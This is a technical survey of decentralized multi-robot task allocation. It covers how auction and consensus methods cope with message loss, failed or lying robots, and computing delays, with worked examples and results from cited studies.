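If messages collide, a team can try to send fewer of them. Aznar, Pujol and Díez (2026), in *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, let each robot decide when a negotiation is worth its messages. A robot starts one if any of these is true:

- it has just built a new bundle
- its bid for its main goal has changed by more than a set amount
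- it could beat the known winner of a goal by more than a set margin
- too much time has passed since its last negotiation

In each negotiation, a robot exchanges bundles and bids with its neighbours once. Between negotiations, a *behaviour tree*, which is a list of actions in order of priority, controls the robot. The robot works on its current goal if it still has one, looks for a new goal if it doesn't, and wanders if it finds none. It can retry a failed action without contacting the team.

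The waiting time in the last trigger adapts to conflict. After each negotiation, the robot counts how many goals it has just lost to others. If it lost three or more, it shortens the wait, and if it lost one or none, it lengthens it:

new wait = old wait × adjustment factor, kept between 3 and 8 times a base value.

The published settings lengthen the wait much faster than they shorten it. If the formula uses the usual S-shaped curve, the factor for a calm negotiation is at least 4, so one calm negotiation raises the wait from its minimum to its maximum. A negotiation with many losses shortens the wait by only 5–10%.

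Aznar and colleagues simulated 20 robots with a radio range of 57 metres, rescuing victims in a circular arena 64 metres across. There were always 100 victims, each needing a robot of the right colour within 100 seconds. Each run lasted 3,000 seconds, and the averages below are over 50 runs. In the runs with message loss, the network also had limited bandwidth.

| Method | Messages per run, no failures | Rescues, no failures | Rescues, 30% message loss | Rescues, robots breaking down |
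|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event-triggered CBBA | 557 | 636 | 646 | 591 |
| CBBA every 100 seconds | 1,623 | 656 | 639 | 610 |
| CBBA in clusters with leaders | 2,091 | 437 | 447 | 424 |

The two leading methods both used a behaviour tree. Without failures, the small gap between them was not statistically significant, and the event-triggered version sent about a third as many messages as the other. The two also led at 10% message loss. The event-triggered version rescued slightly more victims at 30% loss than with perfect links, but this rise is probably chance, and loss apparently had no measurable effect on its rescues.

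This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because communication mattered little in this arena. A version of CBBA that negotiated whenever a bundle changed sent 5,428 messages per run and rescued 435 victims. Robots that never communicated rescued about as many. With five victims per robot, a robot that loses a victim to a teammate usually has another nearby. Robots that bid also knew the victims' colours in advance, so they could avoid victims they couldn't help without exchanging messages.

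Sending fewer messages hurts performance when goals are limited. In a run with 100 victims and no replacements, the event-triggered robots made 91 trips to victims of the wrong colour and sent 453 messages, while robots that negotiated after every change made 64 such trips and sent 2,178 messages. With 500 victims at a time, the robots that negotiated after every change rescued about 23% more victims than the event-triggered ones, but sent roughly 34 times as many messages.

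The adaptive wait has a flaw that the experiment was unlikely to expose. A robot that receives no messages loses no goals to others, so it treats the situation as calm and waits longer before trying again. A bad link therefore lengthens the wait, which is the same mistake as reading silence as agreement. Counting replies as well as lost goals would let a robot distinguish a bad link from a calm situation.

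In the runs with breakdowns, each robot had a 0.1% chance per step of failing permanently once the first 500 seconds had passed. Rescues fell by about 7% for both leading methods. The test probably removed only a few robots, because if a step lasted one second, about 92% of them would have failed by the end and rescues would have dropped much further. The methods ranked the same when the chance was 0.01%.

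### Resending, relaying and accepting duplicates

Resending takes fewer resources than any other remedy for scattered losses. Suppose an auctioneer awards a goal and visits it itself if it receives no acknowledgement. This rule led to the double visits that Otte and colleagues counted. Suppose also that each message has a 30% chance of being lost, independently of the others, and that the winner acknowledges every copy of the award it receives.

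| Times the auctioneer sends the award | Only the winner goes | Both go | Only the auctioneer goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 74.0% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 10.6% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 96.5% | 3.2% | 0.2% |

The errors shrink quickly but never reach zero, as the two generals argument implies. Otte and colleagues found that repeating earlier awards during later rounds is an easy way to improve multi-round auctions in general. Spreading the copies over time also helps when losses come in bursts. In the burst model with 30% loss, two copies sent one after the other are both lost 26% of the time. With a gap of ten messages between them, this falls to 11%, close to the 9% for independent losses.

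On a crowded channel, each resent message can collide with other transmissions. Wi-Fi can acknowledge and resend messages automatically if a drone addresses each neighbour separately, and Rantanen and colleagues planned to test this. But a drone with 19 neighbours would then send 19 messages and receive 19 acknowledgements instead of making one broadcast.

When the network is split, repeating a message is useless and the team needs a relay. Rantanen and colleagues cite two extensions of CBBA from 2012 that plan for relays, one of which also sets requirements for the data rate and the error rate. Relaying takes up an agent's time. Suppose C could restore contact between A and B by standing between them but would then have no time for a goal. If A and B used prices or shared their rows, A would take goal 2 and B goal 1 for a total of 18, compared with at most 15 during the break. With CBAA,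 A would take goal 1 and B goal 2 for a total of only 13, so the relay would prevent the duplicate but leave the team worse off.

If agents accept duplicate work, they can complete every goal even when no message arrives. *Distributed Task Allocation Algorithms for Multi-Agent Systems With Very Low Communication* (Bapat, Bora and colleagues, 2022) presents two methods that do this. A simple way to guarantee it is to give each agent all the goals in a different order and let it cross off those that others report as done. If A starts with goal 2, B with goal 1 and C with goal 3, the agents have covered every goal after one trip each. With perfect links they stop there, but without any links they make six more trips in total, because none of them can know that the work is finished.

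If two agents must never meet at a goal, the auctioneer can use the opposite default: after awarding a goal, it never visits it or awards it to anyone else. If the auctioneer sends five copies of the award and each has a 30% chance of being lost, this removes the 3.2% risk of a double visit, but nobody visits the goal 0.2% of the time.

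## Agents that stop or bid falsely

Every method so far has assumed that the agent that wins a goal will go there and do the job. That assumption fails if an agent *stops*, sending no more messages and doing no more work. Silence alone does not show that an agent has stopped, because a robot out of radio range is as silent as one with a dead battery but may still reach its goal. The assumption also fails if an agent *underperforms*, working more slowly than its bid implied. A *Byzantine* agent may send any message, including false bids and different bids to different neighbours.

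Engineers often call accidental faults Byzantine too, because teammates can't always tell them from sabotage. *Swarm Oracle* (2025), a design for robot swarms that report facts about the world to a blockchain, gives two examples. A robot with broken wheels sends no observations, and neither does one that refuses to work. A robot with a dirty sensor can report the same wrong reading as one that lies.

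### A winning bid without a winner

In the CBAA run on the line A–B–C, A won goal 1 with a bid of 10, C won goal 2 with 5 and B won goal 3 with 1. Suppose A now breaks down and stops transmitting. B and C still have A's bid of 10 on their lists. Goal 1 is worth 9 to B and 4 to C, so neither can beat the recorded bid, and max-consensus never lowers it. B and C earn a total of 6, and goal 1 stays assigned to A, which will never reach it.

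Clearing A's bid is not enough, because a CBAA agent that already holds a goal doesn't bid. B and C also have to drop their goals and start again from empty lists. B then takes goal 1 for 9 and C takes goal 2 for 5, for a total of 14, the most the two can earn.

The price auction has a similar problem. It gave goal 2 to A at a price of 5.5, goal 1 to B and goal 3 to C. If A stops, the price stays at 5.5, which is more than goal 2 is worth to C, so C stays on goal 3 and the team earns 12. Agents that share their full rows can recover most easily, since they can delete A's row and solve the problem again, which gives 14.

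The message that clears A's bid can arrive late. If C receives it only after B has bid 9 for goal 1, C must not erase B's bid. Lott and Honary's release messages clear a record only if the record still shows the old claim, and the same check would work here.

### Heartbeats, timeouts and expiring bids

Before anyone can clear A's bid, the team must conclude that A has stopped. Aziz and colleagues describe how the auctioneer in early auction systems could tell that an agent had stopped, because it monitored the goals it had awarded. *Multi-Agent Algorithms for Collective Behavior* (2021) recounts a box-pushing test of one such system, MURDOCH. When one robot fails, the remaining robot pushes alone, and when the failed robot recovers, it rejoins and they finish together.

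Without an auctioneer, agents have to check whether their neighbours are still running. They usually do this with a *heartbeat*, a short message that each agent sends at regular intervals. If a neighbour's heartbeats stop for longer than a fixed *timeout*, the agent treats that neighbour as dead and tells the others. Methods that save messages by treating silence as "no change" need heartbeats most, because without them a stopped agent looks the same as one with no changes to report.

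The right timeout depends on how the link loses messages. Suppose each agent sends one heartbeat per second over a link that loses 30% of them. If losses are independent, an agent that waits for three missed heartbeats in a row declares a live neighbour dead about 68 times an hour, and one that waits for ten does so about once in three days. If losses come in bursts at the same overall rate, as in Lott and Honary's model, waiting for ten gives about 39 false alarms an hour. Reducing these to one a day requires a timeout of nearly a minute, and if a goal's holder really has stopped, no agent works on that goal during that time.

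A team can also let bids expire. Each agent renews the bids for its goals at intervals, and everyone deletes a bid that its owner has not renewed in time. If A stops, its bid of 10 expires without anyone having to declare A dead. Agents that relay a bid must also pass on its age. If B and C restarted the clock each time they heard A's bid from one another, the bid would never expire.

The team also loses value if it declares a live agent dead. Suppose A is only out of range and still on its way to goal 1. If B and C clear its bid, B sets off for goal 1 too and nobody does goal 3, so the team earns 15 instead of 16 and B wastes a trip. If A has really stopped and B and C wait, they earn 6 instead of 14. If the wasted trip counts as a loss of 3, a false alarm loses 4 in total and a missed failure loses 8, so the team should clear A's bid once it thinks there is more than a one in three chance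 that A has stopped. That threshold should be higher if two agents at one goal could collide.

### Standby agents

A team can prepare for failures by naming a standby for each goal during the original auction, and the natural choice is the runner-up. In the running example, B has the second-highest benefit for goal 1, so it would take over as soon as it received word that A had stopped.

*Design-for-Failure in Multi-Robot Systems through Integrated Architectures and Proactive Successor Allocation* (Hu, 2026) compared standbys with a fresh auction among the healthy robots. Four simulated robots worked in a small warehouse, using an algorithm related to CBBA that also considers how much each robot can carry. In each run, a robot failed at a random moment on its route. Both approaches completed every goal across 30 runs.

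| Goals | Makespan, new auction | Makespan, standby | Recovery messages, new auction | Recovery messages, standby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.3 | 35.0 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 42.9 | 51.4 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 58.4 | 73.6 | 12.5 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 74.8 | 91.2 | 16.4 | 5.7 |

The standbys took over with no measurable delay, while the new auctions caused an average delay of at most 0.07 seconds. However, the standbys made the whole mission 20–38% longer. Hu attributes this to the missing re-optimisation. The team picks a standby before it knows when the failure will happen or where the agents will be by then.

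Hu also measures the delays from when the team detects the failure, so they leave out the timeout. With a timeout of even a few seconds, the difference between the two recovery methods would be negligible compared with the total delay.

The saving in messages is more useful. The new auction used three messages per orphaned goal, one for each healthy robot, while the standby used one. Three messages are easy to handle, but in a team of a hundred the auction might need 99 per goal, on a channel where messages collide. Standbys therefore suit large teams with poor radio better than the small warehouse where Hu tested them.

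The simulated robots all failed by going silent at once. Such losses can have mild effects when goals are plentiful, as in the event-triggered rescue experiment.

### Agents that underperform

A robot with a slipping wheel still sends heartbeats, and its bids still look normal. If it knows about the fault, it can lower its bid. Suppose damage reduces robot A's benefit for goal 1 from 10 to 7. In CBBA, A can announce a bid of 7, and robot B can win the goal with 9, but in CBAA, A's old bid of 10 stays on every robot's list, so B's 9 cannot win.

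If a robot can't detect its own fault, another part of the system has to compare its progress with what the team expected. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Cline, Macaranas and Farzan, 2026) tracks the fraction of its job that each robot has completed. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, predicts the next value. The detector raises an alarm if the measured value is too far from the prediction, or if progress nearly stops for several samples.

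A single alarm has no effect, but after a set number of consecutive alarms a robot becomes a "suspect", and after a longer run it counts as faulty. The allocator adds a moderate penalty to a suspect's assignments, so it uses the robot only if no healthier substitute exists. It can exclude a faulty robot altogether. A further penalty on every change of assignment keeps the team from reshuffling its work each time a robot is suspected.

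Waiting for several alarms makes detection slower but more accurate. If each sample has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the samples are independent, three false alarms in a row happen about once in 8,000 samples. At ten samples a second, requiring three in a row replaces 1,800 false alarms an hour per robot with four or five false suspicions, and adds a delay of at least 0.2 seconds. Real errors often persist from one sample to the next, which would make false suspicions more common.

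Unlike a timeout, the detector of Cline and colleagues doesn't treat silence as a fault. When measurements stop arriving, the filter's uncertainty grows, and past a set limit the detector declares no new faults. A short radio outage therefore doesn't get a healthy robot declared faulty, but a robot that fails along with its radio goes undetected, so a team needs a timeout as well. One central solver made the assignments. In the default simulation, four robots shared three goals and only one goal had a second qualified robot, which left little room to test reassignment.

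### One inflated bid

Max-consensus does not protect against false bids. Suppose C bids 1,000 for all three goals on the line A–B–C and then does nothing. A and B copy the 1,000s as they would a truthful highest bid. After two rounds neither has a valid goal, and the team's total reward is zero.

Agents that agree on an average can protect themselves by discarding extreme values. In the best-known method, W-MSR, each agent ignores a fixed number of the highest and lowest values it receives. *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (2012) defines success for such methods as agreement on a value within the range of the honest agents' starting values. This is reasonable for a temperature reading, where any value in that range will do, but in an auction the agents must agree on the highest bid. The honest bids for goal 1 are 10, 9 and 4, so an agent that discarded the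 highest would exclude A, the best agent for that goal.

With time-discounted rewards, no honest bid can exceed what the goal would be worth on immediate arrival, so agents could reject any higher bid. A careful attacker would stay below that limit, and C needs to bid only 10.1 to take goal 1 from A. More generally, *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) states that in agreement methods only the agent itself knows its starting value, so nobody can detect a lie about that value if the agent then follows every rule.

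Agents could send their positions instead of bids and let others calculate the benefits, but an attacker can falsify a position too. *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2025) simulated this in a taxi-like service with real request data from San Francisco. Some vehicles reported false locations, won pickups from a central dispatcher and left the passengers waiting.

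Their main result is that an operator who watches only the length of the queue could miss the attack. The queue of waiting requests stayed bounded throughout, because passengers cancelled when their deadlines passed. If one request arrives every minute and each expires after ten minutes, about ten are waiting at any time even if nobody is ever picked up. Francos and colleagues therefore recommend counting missed deadlines over the whole operation as well as the length of the queue.

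### Rebuilding the bids every round

In standard CBBA, an attacker can place very high false bids on every goal and then leave the network. No other agent has newer information about those bids, so they block the goals permanently.

Wang, Hudack and Mou (2021), in *Distributed Algorithm with Resilience for Multi-Agent Task Allocation*, avoid this by discarding all bids after each auction. In their iterated auction-consensus algorithm (IACA), each iteration has four steps:

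1. Each agent writes a new list of bids. For a goal in its bundle, it bids the reward it now expects. For any other goal, it bids the reward for doing that goal after its whole current bundle, or zero if the bundle is full.
2. The agents run plain max-consensus for at least as many exchanges as the network diameter, so that all of them have the same highest bids and bidders.
3. Each agent checks its bundle in order. If another agent has outbid it on a goal, it releases that goal and all later ones.
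4. An agent that has lost nothing and has room adds one goal, the one with the highest bid among the new goals it has won.

IACA needs no timestamps because bids do not carry over from one iteration to the next. If an agent falls far behind schedule, its new bids for later goals drop and other agents can win those goals.

In 100 random simulations with 20 agents that could all hear each other, IACA earned between 0.998 and 1.0015 times CBBA's reward. IACA is slow on sparse networks because each agent adds at most one goal per iteration. If 20 agents in a line each take 20 goals, they need at least 20 iterations of 19 exchanges, or 380 in total. Wang and colleagues found that IACA often needed less communication than CBBA, though CBBA needed slightly less for long bundles. But they counted as many exchanges as the network's diameter for every CBBA auction, while standard CBBA needs only one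 exchange before it bids again.

In a resilience test, a simulated attacker joined in iteration 3, made large bids for every goal and left in iteration 8. With CBBA, the team's reward fell to zero and stayed there. With IACA, the reward stopped growing during the attack and rose again as soon as the attacker left. Judging by its published rules, IACA should have done even worse during the attack, because an agent that is outbid on the first goal in its bundle should release every goal it holds.

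An attacker that stays can therefore block IACA indefinitely. IACA has no step for identifying or excluding the attacker, although Wang and colleagues argue that it would expose itself by continually broadcasting false bids.

Rebuilding the lists also removes a stopped agent's bids without any timeout, but its goal is reassigned only if another agent has room for it. With one goal per agent, IACA reaches the assignment A1, B2, C3 in the running example, for a total of 16. If A stops, its bid of 10 disappears in the next iteration. But B and C have full bundles and bid zero for goal 1, so their total is 6 when it could be 14.

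IACA in effect lets every bid expire after one iteration. If CBBA's bids also expired, it would have much the same protection against an attacker that leaves, because nobody would renew the attacker's bids.

### Bidding again for lost goals

An attacker can also prevent agreement without a huge bid by repeatedly bidding for goals it has lost, which Mirzaei and Esposito call a *rebidding attack*. They showed in software tests that agents may then never agree, so a single agent can deny service to the whole team.

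When agents build bundles of goals, an attacker can take the first goal in agent A's bundle by outbidding A, which makes A release every goal it added later. Once A has rebuilt its bundle, the attacker can release the goal, wait for A to take it back and bid again.

Mirzaei and Esposito propose a partial defence and leave a thorough design as an open question. Every agent signs its messages with a unique identity and keeps a history of its direct neighbours' bids. If a neighbour bids again for a goal it has lost, the agent ignores the bid.

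Illegitimate bids are hard to recognise. In the earlier CBBA example with three goals on a line, robot A legitimately bid again for the goal at −3 after losing it, because it no longer had to visit the goal at 5 first. A neighbour that checked only for repeat bids would have wrongly flagged A. To judge the bid correctly, the neighbour would also have to know the order of A's bundle and which earlier goal A had lost. Signatures stop an attacker from forging A's bids or altering them while relaying them, but they don't provide this information.

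### The one-third limit

A Byzantine agent can also give different neighbours different bids. Suppose all three agents can hear each other, and C tells A it bids 11 for goal 1 but tells B it bids nothing. A gives up the goal, B believes A still has it, and C stays where it is.

With three agents, A and B can't resolve conflicting bids from C by comparing the messages they received. If C tells A that it bid 11 but tells B that it made no bid, A reports a bid of 11 to B. B would receive the same messages if C were honest and A were lying, so it can't tell which of them is lying. With a fourth agent, D, the honest agents can take a majority vote. If C sends 11 to A and nothing to B and D, then A, B and D exchange what they received and all conclude, by two reports to one, that C made no bid.

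Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved around 1980 that, without signatures, agents can guarantee agreement only if fewer than one third of them are faulty. *Resilience for Distributed Consensus with Constraints* (2022) gives the limit as (m − 1)/3 faulty agents among m, so four agents can tolerate one and seven can tolerate two. It notes that classical agreement methods require a lot of computation from each agent.

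Signatures relax the one-third limit on faulty agents. If C signs its bid of 11, A can forward the signed bid to B as proof that C made it. When messages always arrive on time, the agents can then agree no matter how many of them are faulty. If messages may be late by an unknown amount, as on most radio links, the one-third limit applies even with signatures.

This kind of agreement establishes what an agent bid, but not whether the bid was honest. If C sends the same signed bid of 11 to everyone, all the agents agree that C has won goal 1, but C still doesn't go there.

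The protection also slows the robots' work. Hu tested a method that required all robots to reach Byzantine agreement, through a blockchain, on every change to the shared records. With four robots, it completed 1 of 2 goals, 3 of 4 and 4 of 10, while the three methods without Byzantine agreement completed all of them. Hu tested each number of goals on only one fixed warehouse layout, so the exact percentages mean little, but robots that wait for a vote on each step clearly have less time to work.

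### Agreement among language models

The one-third limit assumes agents that follow the rules exactly, and language models don't. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of models to settle on one number, with no reason to prefer any value. Agreement was unreliable even without an attacker and got worse as groups grew. Most failures were timeouts or stalled discussions, and few came from an attacker shifting the agreed number. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) tested 15 honest copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a growing number of Byzantine agents. Agreement could fail even with few enough Byzantine agents that theory guarantees it is possible.

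*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) gives only weak evidence about auctions, because its agents answered school mathematics questions. In networks of seven agents, language models kept reaching correct answers with up to six malicious agents, while traditional agents failed once more than two or three were malicious. But a model can check a mathematics answer for itself, however many others dispute it, whereas it can't check another agent's private benefit for a goal in the same way.

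### Blocklists built from accusations

Agents can check whether somebody did the work. If C wins goal 1 and A later passes by and finds it undone, A has evidence against C. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) describes how agents can turn such evidence into a shared blocklist.

A robot that observes misbehaviour signs an accusation, which its teammates forward through the network. Byzantine robots can make accusations too, so if honest robots never accuse each other, an accusation proves only that the accuser or the accused is Byzantine. Each robot selects as many accuser–accused pairs as possible from the accusations, with no robot in more than one pair, and blocks both members of every pair. Each pair contains at least one Byzantine robot, so the team never blocks more honest robots than Byzantine ones. Robots with the same accusations get the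 same blocklist because they run the same pairing program.

Wardega and colleagues simulated 200 honest and 100 Byzantine robots tracking a moving target. Within about 400 time steps, every honest robot had blocked all the Byzantine ones and was tracking the target almost without error. To tolerate 100 attackers, W-MSR would have needed each robot to have at least 201 neighbours, whereas the blocklist needs only a network that stays connected after the loss of any 100 robots. The line A–B–C cannot tolerate even one attacker, because B could refuse to forward accusations between A and C.

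If the team blocks both the accuser and the accused, blocking 100 Byzantine robots also blocks 100 of the 200 honest ones. This does little harm in target tracking, since a blocked robot can still follow the target and relay other robots' messages. An auction that ignored blocked robots' bids would lose much more. For example, if A accuses C and the team blocks both, B can earn at most 9 alone, while A and B together could earn 18. Letting blocked robots take leftover goals would recover part of the loss.

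Wardega and colleagues did not test goal assignment, where honest mistakes are more likely. A robot that arrives late or breaks down leaves its goal undone, as a lying robot does, and wrongly accusing it undermines the reasoning behind the pairs. The method also assumes a fixed team with identities issued in advance, so that one attacker can't pose as many robots.

### Trust scores and membership rules

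In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025) have robots judge senders by the radio signal instead of the message's content. Each transmission gets a score between 0 and 1, and scores above one half suggest a genuine sender. A robot adds up how far a neighbour's scores lie above or below one half and trusts the neighbour while the sum is not negative. The chance of misjudging a neighbour has an upper bound that shrinks exponentially with the number of messages. If genuine senders' scores average 0.6, this bound falls below 1% after 231 messages. If they average 0.7, it does so after 58.

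Until trust scores become reliable, a robot relies mostly on its own starting value and gradually gives more weight to its neighbours. A slower change brings the final value closer to what the honest robots would have reached alone, but delays agreement. Ballotta and colleagues prove that the honest robots can agree despite any number of malicious ones. However, the proof is for averages, where later messages dilute an early mistake. With max-consensus, one false bid accepted in the first round would stay on the list, so an auction would have to wait for reliable scores or rebuild its bids as IACA does.

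Teams that let strangers join face an even harder problem. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), the robots manage their own membership through rules on a blockchain. One experiment began with 12 robots and continually added new ones, each with a 50% chance of being Byzantine. The swarm nearly tripled in size, then shrank as it removed members. With one setting, it removed almost all the Byzantine robots that used a cleverer attack.

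The detection rule also removed many honest robots. To catch robots that coordinated their lies, it flagged estimates that were suspiciously close to the swarm's average. Honest robots' estimates also move towards the average as they come to agree, so the rule was more likely to flag them the better they cooperated.

*Swarm Oracle* takes a milder approach and never expels a robot. A faulty robot loses reputation but can regain it if it recovers. An auction could use the same idea by multiplying each bid by the share of its past goals that the bidder completed. If C had finished only half of its goals, its false bid of 12 for goal 1 would count as 6, and A would keep the goal with 10. A patient attacker could still complete small jobs honestly until its reputation was good enough to win an important one.

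## Total benefit against time per step

Robots and goals move, batteries drain and new goals appear, so a team has to update its assignment every few seconds, or several times a second. The time per step is the time one update takes, including computation and messages. Assignments with a higher total benefit usually take longer to find, and past some point a better assignment comes too late to be useful.

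### Rounds, messages and scorings

For CBBA,

time per step = number of rounds × (time for one bidding pass + time for one exchange).

The bidding pass consists mostly of *scorings*. A scoring is one calculation of how much a goal would add if the agent visited it at a given point in its route.

On small teams, the exchanges take up most of each step. Goarin, Zhou and Loianno (2026), in *Graph Neural Planning and Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Communication-Constrained Unlabeled Motion Planning*, flew four quadrotors that renewed their plans on board with two exchanges per renewal. The computing took about 1 millisecond and each exchange about 26. Each robot had to wait for messages from all its neighbours before continuing, so a full renewal took 51 to 134 milliseconds, depending on the robot. A faster processor would have saved almost no time. With many goals or a slow processor, scoring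 takes up most of the step instead.

### How many scorings CBBA needs

Buckman, How and Choi, in *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation*, write out the bidding pass line by line, and the number of scorings follows from it. Suppose there are n goals and an agent already holds k of them. It has n − k goals left to consider, and it tries each one at k + 1 positions: before the first stop, between any two stops, or at the end. Adding one goal to the bundle therefore takes (n − k)(k + 1) scorings. An agent that fills a bundle of length L does this for k = 0, 1, and so on up to L − 1:

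scorings = Σₖ n(k + 1) − Σₖ k(k + 1) = nL(L + 1)/2 − (L − 1)L(L + 1)/3 = L(L + 1)(3n + 2 − 2L)/6.

In the line example with three goals, a robot that plans to visit all three needs 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 scorings, and the formula also gives 10. With 50 goals the bundle length makes a large difference:

| Bundle length L | Scorings per agent per pass, 50 goals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 148 |
| 5 | 710 |
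| 10 | 2,420 |
| 50 | 22,100 |

Each scoring also takes longer as routes grow. If the objective is total distance, a new stop changes only the legs next to it. With time-discounted reward, it delays every later stop, so a simple program recalculates the whole route for each scoring. The pass then calculates 2,580 arrival times at L = 5 and 563,550 at L = 50, a 218-fold increase, while the number of scorings grows 31-fold. An agent that clears its bundle at the start of every round, as CBBA's guarantees require, repeats the whole pass each time.

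Suppose a team needs eight rounds and each exchange takes 26 milliseconds. The processors in this table are hypothetical.

| Time per scoring | Time per step, L = 5 | Time per step, L = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 0.21 s | 0.38 s |
| 100 microseconds | 0.78 s | 17.9 s |

On the fast processor the team should save rounds. On the slow one it should first save scorings.

### Why a late plan can be worth less

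Robots A and B are waiting for a plan at positions 0 and 10 on a line. Goal P is at 4 and moves right at one unit per second, and goal Q is at 6 and moves left at the same speed. A method that takes two seconds plans from these starting positions and correctly sends A to P and B to Q, for a total distance of 8. But by the time it finishes, P is at 6 and Q is at 4, so each robot has 6 units to go and the total is 12. A method that takes almost no time could plan from the positions at the two-second mark and send A to Q and B to P, for a total of 8. Even if its routes were a quarter longer than necessary, the total would be 10, which is still less than 12.

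Stationary goals can lose value too. In the three-agent example, the best assignment is worth 21 and the greedy one 16. If every benefit loses a tenth of its current value per unit of time while the agents wait, the best assignment is worth more only if it is found less than about 2.6 units after the greedy one.

Goarin and colleagues measured the effect of delay on ten simulated quadrotors that replanned every half second. The goals stood still, but the robots' information about each other went out of date as they flew. With a total message delay of 0.2 seconds, the team took 3.8% longer to reach all the goals when forming a circle and 5.5% longer when spreading over a zone. With a delay of 0.6 seconds, which exceeds the interval between plans, the increases were 31.8% and 39.2%. Each task used a single layout, run ten times, so the exact percentages could differ for other layouts.

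A team can update its plan more often, without computing faster, by overlapping stages of the work. *NeuroMesh* (Zhou, Shetye and colleagues, 2026) runs three stages at once: preparing a robot's own data, exchanging and combining messages, and producing the output. While one stage handles the current data, the next handles data from the previous step. The slowest stage determines how often a new plan appears, but the data behind each plan is as old as the combined time of all three stages. If the stages took 10, 26 and 10 milliseconds, a new plan would appear every 26 milliseconds, based on data 46 milliseconds old. Overlapping therefore helps a team that updates its plan too rarely, but it doesn't help two robots whose goals have already crossed.

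### Shorter bundles

Given the formula, the obvious way to reduce the time per step is to shorten the bundle. But a robot whose bundle holds only one or two goals can't plan a trip past several goals that lie close together.

Lott and Honary (2026), in *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, measured this cost for three methods: ACBBA, the asynchronous version of CBBA; PI, which keeps the later goals when it loses one; and HIPC, in which robots predict their teammates' plans. Four simulated robots visited ten known goals on a 19 × 19 grid, in 300 layouts, with bundle lengths from 1 to 12. With ten goals, 12 amounts to no limit. These are the changes when the limit rose from 1 to 12 and every message arrived:

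| Method | Total distance | Makespan |
|---|---|---|
| ACBBA | −19.0% | +45.6% |
| PI | −23.0% | +94.3% |
| HIPC | −31.8% | +67.6% |

For ACBBA, going from unlimited bundles to one goal at a time cuts the scorings in a full pass from 220 to 10. The team travels 80.9 steps instead of 65.6, but it finishes after 23.4 steps instead of 34.1. So a team that wants to finish early can save computing time without finishing later. Long bundles let a few robots collect most of the goals while the others do little, which shortens the total distance but lengthens the longest route.

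Message loss makes long bundles worse even for total distance. When a quarter of the messages were lost, the best length for ACBBA and PI fell from 12 to 2. With ACBBA, a team that kept the length chosen on perfect links travelled 14.4% further and had a 30.0% longer makespan. With PI, the increases were 7.2% and 41.8%. Lott and Honary suggest that long bundles leave more outdated claims unresolved when messages go missing. HIPC still did best with long bundles, probably because each robot works out much of the team's plan for itself. The same shift to short bundles appeared with 5 and 20 goals, though each was tested on only 25 layouts. The study tested one loss rate and no bursts, so the best length on a real radio link could differ, but it makes sense to test short bundles before relying on long ones.

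### Replanning part of the assignment

When one new goal appears, most of the old assignment is usually still good. If CBBA agents keep their bundles and bid only on the new goal, they agree after about as many rounds as the network diameter, but an agent whose bundle is full can't bid, even if it is right next to the goal. If all the agents clear their bundles and start again, they can rearrange the whole assignment, but in the worst case the number of rounds is the number of goals times the diameter.

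Buckman and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agents release only some of their goals, then bid on those and the new one. They must release the goals with the lowest bids, which each agent added to its bundle last. If an agent released an earlier goal and kept the later ones, its bids would no longer fall from one goal to the next, and the team might never agree.

The agents can choose these goals in two ways. In the local version, each agent releases its own last few goals. In the team version, every agent sorts the shared list of winning bids, and the team releases the goals with the lowest bids. If the team had already agreed on the old assignment, the team version needs at most about as many rounds as the number of released goals times the diameter. The local version has no such limit, because an agent with a single goal might release it even if the greedy procedure would have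 fixed that goal first, and this can reopen the whole assignment.

The number of goals to release follows from the time available:

goals to release = response time ÷ (network diameter × time per exchange).

With one second, a diameter of 4 and 26 milliseconds per exchange, the team can release nine goals. Involving only the agents near the new goal would reduce the diameter and leave time to release more.

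In 100 simulated runs, eight drones first divided 80 goals among themselves, and then eight new goals arrived one after another. The partial versions released 24 goals each time. Keeping all bundles needed the fewest rounds and starting over needed the most, with the team version in between. The local version was faster than a full restart on average but sometimes just as slow. The team's score gain was closer to a full restart's when the drones released some goals than when they released none, though the results varied a lot because a full restart is itself only greedy. The drones had room for more goals than existed, so the test didn't cover nearly full robots, for which keeping all bundles should do worse.

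### Waiting for several new goals

A team can also renew its assignment less often. In *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems*, Lott and Honary (2026) had four simulated robots visit 50 goals, of which 42 appeared during the mission. In four versions, the robots learned of new goals immediately or in groups of two, four or eight. In a fifth, they learned of new goals once four had accumulated or ten seconds had passed. Each robot stood still while computing, so slow computing delayed the mission as it would in reality.

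Waiting to fill a batch delays visits when goals are rare. If a goal appears every 13 seconds on average, the first of four waits about 40 seconds for the others, and the average wait for the four is about 20 seconds. In the experiment, batches of four delayed visits to new goals by 20 to 24 seconds at this rate. The ten-second limit removed most of the delay. For HIPC, the average time from a goal's appearance to its first visit was 14.2 seconds without batching, 34.3 with batches of four and 21.4 with the limit.

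Batching saved computing work less reliably. On a fast robot computer, it reduced the work in most of the 48 comparisons but increased it in at least 11. When goals arrived quickly, CBAA did 23% more computing work with batches of four because the robots made more decisions and each one took longer.

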